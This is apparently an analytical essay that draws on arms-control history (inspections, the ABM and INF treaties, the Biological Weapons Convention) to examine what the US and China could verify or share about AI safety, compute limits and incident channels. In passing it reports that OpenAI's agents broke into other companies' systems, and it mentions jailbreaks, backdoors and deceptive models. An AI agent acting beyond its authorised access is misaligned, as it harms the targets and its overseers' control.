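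Coe and Vaynman believe inspectors could have checked limits on armies and aircraft, because British and French officials thought inspections in defeated Germany had worked. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes those inspections less favourably. Many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods, and inspectors found it hard to tell which machines were for weapons. Rhein-Metall, for example, disguised its artillery production as railway work. Inspections might therefore have failed even if Britain had had nothing to hide.

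In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers and let inspectors check. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. In 1972 the two countries did limit long-range missiles in the SALT I agreement, relying on satellites instead of inspectors. They set the limits on missile silos rather than missiles because satellites could count only the silos.

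Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control became possible mainly because satellites improved. Vaynman and Volpe stress that Soviet nuclear missiles had also become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched nuclear missiles and space rockets from similar pads, but it later put the missiles in underground silos. The balance of power had changed too. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, but by the 1970s the two were roughly equal. Any of these changes could have made agreement easier.

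### Which weapons are easiest to limit?

Vaynman and Volpe asked how two properties of a technology affect the chance of an agreement. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. A warship is easy to distinguish from a cargo ship, for example, but a military drone may look just like a civilian one. The more widely a country uses a technology, the more an inspector can learn about matters outside the agreement.

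They classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since about 1760. Some changed over time, so there are 29 cases in total.

| Are military uses easy to recognise? | How widely is it used? | Cases | Examples | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970; early satellites | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
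| Yes | Widely | 16 | Warships, tanks, aircraft | Agreements that relied on spying or limited inspections |
| No | Narrowly | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections or narrow limits |
| No | Widely | 5 | Drones, cyber weapons, later satellites | Almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they didn't mention any wider military danger. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

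Satellites became harder to limit as they became more useful. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. They were also unwilling to let Soviet inspectors examine their satellites, on which their armed forces increasingly depended.

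The pattern fits the theory well, but Vaynman and Volpe both proposed the theory and classified the cases. A missing agreement may also mean that nobody wanted one. Vaynman and Volpe recognise this problem, and left out components such as semiconductors partly because counting them would have inflated their results. They expect AI to belong in the hardest category.

### An arms treaty as a way to get ahead

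The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited systems for shooting down incoming missiles. Many of its supporters thought such systems made nuclear war more likely, because a country with good defences might hope to strike first and then stop the few missiles its victim had left.

Others supported arms control because they wanted to beat the Soviet Union. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) traces the argument inside the Nixon administration. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics would eventually produce a much better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build. In 1969 Laird proposed a system with a dozen sites. The Senate split 50–50 over funding the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie.

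Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for the whole system, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to the few sites Congress would allow the United States. When the Senate later seemed willing to pay for more, they pressed for a treaty that gave the United States four sites for every Soviet one. Nixon eventually decided that Moscow would accept only equal numbers, and the treaty allowed each side two sites, later reduced to one.

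The competitors still got much of what they wanted. The treaty let the United States keep testing some defences and researching new ones, and either side could withdraw. Laird and Packard saw it as a way to hold the Soviet Union back until American technology and politics were ready. The officials who feared missile defences immediately got the limits they wanted. In December 2001, when many American conservatives thought the technology was ready, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the treaty.

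The treaty shows how rivals can reach an agreement while at least one of them is trying to get ahead. In principle, this can happen even in a strictly zero-sum contest if the two sides disagree about the future. Suppose each government cares only about its lead over the other, and a treaty will shift that lead by 10 points in favour of one of them. If Washington and Moscow each think they have a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects to gain 4 points, so both sign even though one of them will lose 10.

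A cautious government would ask why its rival was so willing to sign, much as Congressman Floyd Spence did. The ABM Treaty also saved both sides from an expensive race to build defences, so it was not purely a bet of this kind. Maurer notes that evidence of Soviet motives is limited, so we know much more about what the Americans hoped to gain than about why the Soviet Union agreed.

### Did Soviet beliefs change before the INF Treaty?

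The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Crews could move these missiles at night on mobile launchers, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. When talks began in the early 1980s, the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it thought the inspectors would spy.

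Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspections before they signed an arms control agreement. In the summer of 1986, about a year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze argued that the inspections the Americans wanted were harmless enough. At a Politburo meeting in August, General Sergei Akhromeev objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions there were, but the political leaders overruled him. That autumn, Gorbachev's advisers worked on proposals for inspecting missile factories, and the following April he offered the Americans more access than they were willing to give in return.

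Soviet leaders changed their view of how much harm inspectors could do. Shevardnadze later wrote that the old secrecy had mostly served to hide Soviet weaknesses. The records that Coe and Vaynman cite do not show that Soviet leaders had seen the arms race as zero-sum, or that they stopped doing so in 1986.

The cost of their military gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to want a treaty. The CIA estimated in 1978 that the Soviet Union spent 11 to 13 percent of its national income on its armed forces, and independent estimates from the late 1980s were 15 to 17 percent. But this spending had been a heavy burden for years while Soviet leaders refused inspections, so it cannot by itself explain why they agreed to a treaty when they did. It may have mattered more in the 1980s because the economy was under greater pressure.

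Gorbachev may also have had political reasons to accept inspections, which would embarrass the generals and could give him more control over them. Some observers also think he made concessions on arms because he needed a success at home. Jervis concludes that changes inside the Soviet Union did more for arms control than new technology or shifts in power. That conclusion fits the timing, but Gorbachev brought both new beliefs and new political interests, so it doesn't separate their effects.

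The Americans also had to reconsider inspections once the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept them, because officials in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. They nicknamed their own plan "Fruit Loops" because it might have let the inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. The United States had sometimes proposed inspections it did not want, confident that Moscow would refuse, and the Soviet refusals had hidden its reluctance.

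In the end, each side could keep monitors at only one of the other's missile factories, for up to 13 years. The Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage but different second stages. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the exit that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the container, which reduced what inspectors could learn about the permitted missile. But the scanner probably did not cause the Soviet change of mind, because the Soviets had offered to let inspectors inside their factories, which would have revealed far more. Coe and Vaynman think that some of these offers were bluffs, but that the advisers' papers show serious interest.

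The United States and the Soviet Union still distrusted each other when they signed the INF Treaty. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the Soviet Union was breaking the ABM Treaty at the time by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and it didn't resolve that dispute until 1989. The United States agreed to the INF Treaty anyway because it could check Soviet compliance itself.

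### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, making or storing biological weapons. It has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

The ban on biological weapons is hard to verify because germs are microscopic, many have peaceful uses, and the same industry can produce medicines and weapons. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts no arms control agreement on modern biotechnology. They treat the Biological Weapons Convention as an exception that supports the theory, because nobody could verify compliance. A signed treaty is weak support for a theory that predicts no agreement, but the Soviet violation does show why verification mattered.

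It also shows that a signature is poor evidence of what a government believes. A state that wants to limit biological weapons has a reason to sign, but so does one that hopes its rivals will disarm while it secretly continues its own program. Without inspections, other governments cannot tell the two apart.

Better relations after the Cold War did not solve the problem. According to a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States had a chance in the 1990s to strengthen the convention with routine inspections. By then it knew about the Soviet programme and still wasn't sure that Russia had ended it. But it turned the inspections down, mainly to keep inspectors from seeing its own work on defences against biological weapons.

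### Can political upheaval create an opening?

Vaynman argues that enemies are more likely to reach arms control agreements when political change in one country makes its rival less sure what to expect. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest can have this effect, even if nobody knows whether the change is for the better.

The table illustrates her argument with a state deciding how to limit an arms race. Doing nothing is worth 0. Informal restraint is worth 5 if the rival also holds back and −10 if it cheats. An agreement with light monitoring is worth 4.5 or −5, because monitoring is a burden but catches some cheating. One with intrusive inspections is worth 3 or −1.

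| Chance that the rival will comply | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intrusive inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.25 | 4.03 | 2.80 | Informal restraint |
| 80% | 2.00 | 2.60 | 2.20 | Light monitoring |
| 50% | −2.50 | −0.25 | 1.00 | Intrusive inspections |
| 10% | −8.50 | −4.05 | −0.60 | No agreement |

A state that has always relied on its rival's restraint may become less confident in it after the rival's government changes. If it thought the chance of restraint was 95 percent and now thinks it is 80 percent, it will want a written agreement with some monitoring. Vaynman calls this hedging. A state that was almost certain its rival would cheat may decide after a similar change that the odds are about even. It then has a reason to try an agreement with intrusive inspections, which she calls risking.

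Vaynman uses the INF Treaty as an example of risking. At a meeting with Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had noted in late 1986 that the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's midterm losses had weakened Reagan at home. But Vaynman has to infer that this made Soviet leaders less certain about American policy, because precise accounts of their thinking are scarce. She also studies agreements between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Egypt, which helps show whether the argument applies beyond the superpowers.

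Vaynman says that uncertainty creates the opportunity for arms control and that trust is unnecessary. But for enemies, becoming less certain that a rival will cheat means thinking it more likely to comply. In the table, the estimated chance of compliance has to rise from 10 percent to more than 25 percent before an agreement becomes worthwhile. Enemies therefore need a more favourable view of each other, but it can fall well short of trust.

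Opportunities for arms control can also be lost. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The two governments had extended it in 2021 despite poor relations, but the treaty allowed only one extension, so keeping its limits in force would have required a new agreement. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made relations much worse. American officials also wanted future limits to include China, so hostility alone may not fully explain why the treaty's limits lapsed.

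### How much can these cases prove?

Rivals have limited their weapons without trusting each other or giving up hope of getting ahead. Zero-sum beliefs may still do harm, because a government convinced it has nothing to gain from an agreement may never open talks. Historians mostly study talks that took place, so the governments with the strongest zero-sum beliefs may be missing from the evidence.

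The reasons governments gave for refusing inspections are also hard to interpret. Fear of spying is a respectable reason to reject a treaty, so an official who simply wanted to win the arms race could use it as an excuse. American and British archives help historians check what officials said in private, but there are fewer records from the Soviet side.

Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that doesn't make them a large sample. Much of the detailed evidence comes from the United States and the Soviet Union, whose negotiators learned from each treaty before working on the next. Some of the 225 agreements Vaynman counted were terms that victors imposed on a defeated enemy, which are little evidence of what the loser believed.

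Between 1987 and 1989, the superpowers failed for a third time to limit anti-satellite weapons, even though the same two governments had just agreed to inspections of their missiles. This comparison comes close to holding beliefs constant. Their improved view of each other was not enough when the weapons were harder to recognise and inspections would have revealed more. To measure the effect of beliefs, we would need a case in which they changed but the weapons and the risks of inspection did not. The Soviet decision to accept missile inspections is the nearest example, but the country's leadership changed and its economic problems grew at about the same time.

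## What can AI rivals verify, and what can they safely tell each other?

A government that considers AI competition strictly zero-sum has no reason to share anything about safety, but one that considers it winner-take-all may still want to share if it fears a catastrophe more than losing.

Suppose sharing a safety technique would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point but also cut a country's own chance of winning by 2 points. Sharing is worthwhile if the difference in value between a safe loss and a catastrophe is more than twice the difference between winning and a safe loss. If the technique had no effect on who won, sharing it would benefit any country that would rather lose than suffer a catastrophe.

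### Which safety measures could survive a winner-take-all belief?

The table applies this test to six kinds of safety measure.

| Measure | What it reveals | Whom it helps most | Could it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | That a system failed, and roughly how | Anyone whose systems have the same fault | Yes, if they leave out technical secrets |
| Evaluation methods | How to get the best performance from a model | Followers, if the methods are new to them | Yes for harmless subjects, rarely for weapons or hacking |
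| Safety research | Methods that may also make AI more useful | Whichever side lacks the method | Sometimes |
| Security practices | How a developer protects its models | Developers with models worth stealing | Yes for general standards, no for details |
| Model access | What a model can do and where it is weak | Followers | Rarely between hostile states |
| Limits on training | How much computing power a side has and how it uses it | Followers, if the leader would otherwise win | Only if the leader doubts its lead will last or greatly fears a catastrophe |

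In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The United States gained from making Soviet weapons safer because a Soviet accident could have started a war. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

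Better security has a less certain effect. If China protected its models better, criminals would find them harder to steal, but so would American spies.

### Where could American and Chinese researchers work together?

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research by the risks of working on them with a rival. Joint research could advance the most capable AI, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

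| Area | Advances AI overall | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

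Protocols score best because they mostly record what both sides already know, such as what counts as an AI incident. Verification research also scores well, because rivals can agree in advance on which facts to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Publishing the code of verification tools and paying people to find flaws in it would make a backdoor harder to hide.

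Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster for safety experiments could also train dangerous models. Evaluations can reveal ways to improve a model's performance. For instance, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks.

These ratings are expert judgements of only the risks of working together, and Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits to later research. Protocols may be the safest subject partly because they commit nobody to much. Governments that developed inspection tools together, for example, could still refuse to let inspectors use them.

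American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and it kept that position through 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers, however, have no foreign co-author. Joint papers show that researchers are willing to cooperate on work they intend to publish, but they are weak evidence of what governments would share in confidence.

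Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for shared concerns instead of low risks. They compared 44 government and company documents collected in April 2024. The American and Chinese documents overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy, and strongly on unreliable systems and on how little users know about the AI they use.

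This is a useful agenda for talks, but weaker evidence that the two governments could reach a bargain. Both want companies to tell users more about AI systems, but that doesn't mean either wants to tell the other more. The sample also contained about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and Trump has since revoked one of the most important American ones, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

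Both studies rate tests of whether a model gives false answers favorably. Reliability is a shared concern, and Bucknall and colleagues say such tests need not reveal sensitive knowledge. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon matter more for preventing a catastrophe, but they are much harder to share.

### Does safety knowledge help a rival race?

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and makes it both better behaved and more useful. If both sides learn such a method at the same time, neither gains on the other, but powerful AI may arrive sooner. If the leader already has the method and the follower learns it, the leader's advantage shrinks.

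Whether the leader should still share the method depends on how much it speeds up the rival compared with how much danger it removes. Suppose the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning with an AI that is sure to be safe. The rival has a 40 percent chance of winning, and its AI would then have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the overall risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. Sharing the method would halve the danger of the rival's AI. If it also raised the rival's chance of winning to 45 percent, the overall risk would fall to 4.5 percent. Sharing would therefore lower the leader's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by 3.5 points. The leader should share if, by its own values, the gap between losing safely and a catastrophe is at least about 1.4 times the gap between winning and losing safely.

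If the method instead raised the rival's chance of winning to 60 percent, the risk would fall only to 6 percent. The leader would give up 20 points of its chance of winning to avoid 2 points of risk, so the ratio would have to be at least 10. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep some methods private, but not all safety knowledge. For example, a warning that a common training method produces deceptive models could prevent an accident without telling a rival how to build a better model.

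### How could rivals verify a limit on training?

A rival would want to check a limit on training more closely than a safety standard, because cheating on the limit could decide the race. It cannot easily tell what a model is for. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out that the same data, algorithms and chips can serve civilian and military purposes. Of these inputs, Hickey considers computing power the most promising to monitor. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling.

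*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that known data centres are used as their owners report, and that nobody has a hidden one. The table summarises the main proposals. Its readiness ratings mostly follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assessed 20 mechanisms in April 2026.

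| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | New chips that never reach a declared site | A country's total computing power and its location | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Satellite images and power monitoring | Large data centres | Their location, size and power use | Usable now |
| On-site inspection | False inventories and undeclared equipment | Security systems and perhaps secret work nearby | Usable now, but takes many inspectors |
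| Automatic classification of workloads | Training by someone who reported other work | When and how heavily a company uses its chips | Usable now with honest operators; unproven against cheats |
| Rerunning parts of a declared training run | False reports of how a developer trained a model | Code, data and the model, unless a secure cluster protects them | Needs research |
| Meters built into chips | How much computation each chip performs | The pace of a company's experiments | Needs research |
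| Whistleblowers and spies | Hidden sites and secret projects | Whatever the source knows | Usable now, with uncertain results |

Inspectors could follow new advanced chips from the factory to a declared data centre because so few companies make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Chips bought before an agreement are harder to trace.

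*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI to show how hard it is to track AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located only about 3 million in its survey of large data centres. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They might miss all of a cheat's 300,000 unregistered chips if these were split among 60 sites of 5,000 each.

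Training a large model used to be much harder when the chips were split between sites, but that protection is weakening. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers scattered across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones. If better algorithms also reduce the computing power that a dangerous model requires, inspectors will have to find ever smaller sites.

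Inside a known data centre, software can try to tell training from other work by measuring power use and network traffic. One classifier was 95 percent accurate, but nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to evade them. Even that accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are forbidden, and the classifier is right about 95 percent of both forbidden and permitted jobs. It would catch 9 or 10 forbidden jobs but also wrongly flag about 50 permitted ones. Inspectors would therefore need a second check that doesn't expose the permitted jobs' code.

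Rerunning part of a job is one such check, but both sides would have to trust the computer that does it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes reducing that problem by monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of the chips inside. Baker and colleagues find plausible solutions to all the technical problems they identify, but warn that a cheat could probably get around devices on or near the chips until engineers have built and tested better ones. Chip meters could take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to matter.

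All these methods measure computing power better than capability. A developer could stay under a training limit and still gain capability by copying a stronger model's abilities, or by giving a finished model more time to reason. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers inspecting training runs for new algorithms, but notes that this can't reveal research in secret data centres. A limit on AI improving itself, like the one Amodei has proposed, would be hard to check from chip counts alone.

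### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of a scientific calculation. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

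Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects similar disputes over AI. He describes an agreement in which the United States and China would tell each other before starting a large training run. The records needed to check compliance could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. The same trade-off between transparency and security blocked many arms treaties, and AI could worsen it because a rival could store apparently harmless records and later use better AI to extract secrets from them. A country that feared this would release less data, and its rival would then become more suspicious and demand more access, which would increase the original fear.

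Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that separates proof of compliance from all other information, and to let the monitored country check what the monitors collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state.

A leader that expected its advantage to last forever would not accept even a perfectly designed verification agreement, because advance warning would give the follower time to respond. The agreement makes sense only if both sides think a small lead would be temporary, or if they fear being surprised more than they value surprising their rival. A belief in one permanent winner can therefore block verification even when it is technically possible.

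Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that verification doesn't have to be perfect if it makes the expected penalty for cheating large enough. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player gains 1 point by cheating on a rival that holds back. If a cheater lost 4 points when caught, a 25 percent chance of detection would be enough to remove the incentive to cheat. But the penalty has to come before an illegal training run produces a decisive AI.

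Wagman suggests that governments agree in advance on which warning signs would require them to slow down, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research. Companies also have difficulty coordinating a slowdown. In the *Racing to Ruin* (2026) model, companies facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals do. When they can't observe each other well, each keeps going while it waits for the others to give in.

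### When does learning that you are behind increase the danger?

Transparency can be dangerous even when it reveals no military secrets, because knowing who is ahead can change how much risk a state takes. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied this by adding luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model. In their version, a state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where the lead is the difference between the two states' scores. A larger m makes a small lead more decisive. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and a 73 percent chance if m is 10.

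Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0.1 and a disaster 0, and the leader takes no risks. The table shows what a state that is behind can gain by cutting its safety level when m is 10.

| How far behind | Expected payoff if fully safe | Best expected payoff from cutting safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

A state that is slightly behind gains most by cutting its safety level to about 0.75, which would give its victory a 25 percent chance of ending in disaster. A state that is far behind gains almost nothing by taking risks. If m is 1, neither gains anything, because a little extra speed is unlikely to change who wins. A state that learns it is behind is therefore most tempted to cut safety when the gap is small enough to close and a small lead is likely to decide the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a trailing state may gamble this way when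 it is close behind a very hostile rival.

A weak state that knows only its own capability can't tell how far behind it is, so it may take risks even when the gap is too large to close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is therefore safer than private knowledge, unless the race is highly decisive. In one of their examples, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once decisiveness (m) exceeds 6, the point at which a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues had studied only the extreme case, in which the better performer always wins.

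Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate their argument. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, which showed Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they hurried to launch their own within four months. The Soviet Union also exaggerated how many long-range missiles it had, hoping to discourage the United States. Americans believed they were behind but could not see the true numbers, so they built missiles faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases show that information can speed up a race, but they don't show that the faster building was less safe.

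The result matters for AI because American and Chinese models are close in capability. Publishing evidence of a near tie could make both sides less careful if leaders believe that a lead of a few months will decide everything, but it should do less harm if they expect the follower to catch up anyway. Evidence that a rival is holding back is more reassuring, though the chip counts and training records that provide it may also reveal the rival's capability.

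### What do AI companies tell each other?

American AI companies already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

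- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them;
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

A company gives away little by warning others of a new jailbreak, but reporting a dangerous capability is riskier because it may reveal what an unreleased model can do.

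The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* said members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used it to develop guidance on prompts that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The Forum published no figures on how often members share or how many attacks this has prevented. The full agreement isn't public either, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders have little evidence of how well it works. The commenter adds that private channels might let companies exchange safety research they would be unwilling to publish.

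The members also have a common interest in keeping some information from Chinese companies. A post called *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models through distillation. If so, competition with China gives American companies a reason to cooperate with each other, but not with Chinese companies.

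Each company would still rather receive warnings than send them. Suppose a warning sets the sender back 3 points in embarrassment and lost advantage, and gives each of the other five members 1 point. The group gains 2 points overall, but the sender ends up 3 points worse off unless the others send warnings in return. Members that expect to need each other's warnings for years have a reason to send their own, though a company that thought it was about to win the race might stop.

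Competition law is a further obstacle. A warning about a security flaw is unlikely to harm customers, but an agreement to delay new models could look like a cartel restricting supply. The Frontier Model Forum says its arrangements comply with competition law, and its issue brief (2026) calls for clearer legal protection for companies that share information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether existing law already allows companies to slow or coordinate releases for safety or they need special protection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

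A narrow exemption for security warnings would carry little of the risk that worries these critics, but it wouldn't let companies coordinate how fast they develop AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hope to launch it by early 2027. The Forum also plans to try sharing information with non-member AI companies, which would test whether the arrangement can work beyond the six companies that signed it.

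## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and why?

In September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The announcement doesn't show that either government has changed its beliefs about the AI race, since both could want such a channel even if they thought the race had only one winner. A better test of their beliefs is to compare all their AI agreements with what they have done to each other's AI industries over the same period.

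### What is in writing?

| Date | Occasion | In writing | Missing, or only reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI summit at Bletchley Park, Britain | A declaration by 28 countries and the European Union that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm | Any limit on what a country may build |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Matching statements by each government that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | A joint text, and any way to check |
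| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | An American fact sheet announcing an AI dialogue and an incident channel | What counts as an incident |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | A Chinese account in which Xi says AI must stay under human control | An agreement on military AI, and talk of "guardrails" |

Only the Bletchley Declaration is a single text that both governments endorsed. In it, they agreed that AI poses a shared hazard but did not commit to any particular action. The nuclear statement is more specific, but each government would probably keep that promise whatever the other did, because neither wants its own machines to start a nuclear war. The statement is therefore little evidence of how either government sees the AI race.

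The September 2026 fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has three sentences on AI. They announce a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, promise another exchange by November, and mention the incident channel. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't limited to systems that far exceed people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side must tell the other. It is unclear, for example, whether the channel would have covered the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems.

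Beijing did not immediately comment on the fact sheet, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article in the state magazine Beijing Review, later reported that the leaders had agreed to make good use of AI dialogues and jointly prevent misuse. It mentioned the incident channel only as something American officials had described.

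The Shenzhen talks produced even less in writing. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. It attributes the line about keeping AI under human control to Xi alone. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The news site BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't say what they are.

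Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more definite agreement the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then spoke of "major military actions", a much weaker promise because it could leave small drone strikes to a machine. Neither version appears in Xinhua's accounts or, according to Voice of America, in any written statement released after the talks.

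### The American turn in 2025

The Trump administration moved away from international agreements on AI in its first year. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by Yaqi Li, lists the steps. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. In June the government dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

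Researchers from the two countries kept meeting. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019, and in January 2026 they updated a shared glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions side by side. Li thinks these contacts survived because private foundations pay for them, whereas cooperation on climate change depended on presidents and shrank when Trump first took office. But most people at such meetings already worry about shared dangers, so the continued meetings are weak evidence of what officials believe.

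Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a meeting between Trump and Xi, apparently their May 2026 summit in Beijing, that restarted official talks on AI risk. Li had written earlier in 2026 that an official framework for AI cooperation might not emerge under Trump.

### Selling chips and withholding them

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The decision is more consistent with the policy of spreading American technology than with a belief that computing power will decide who dominates the world.

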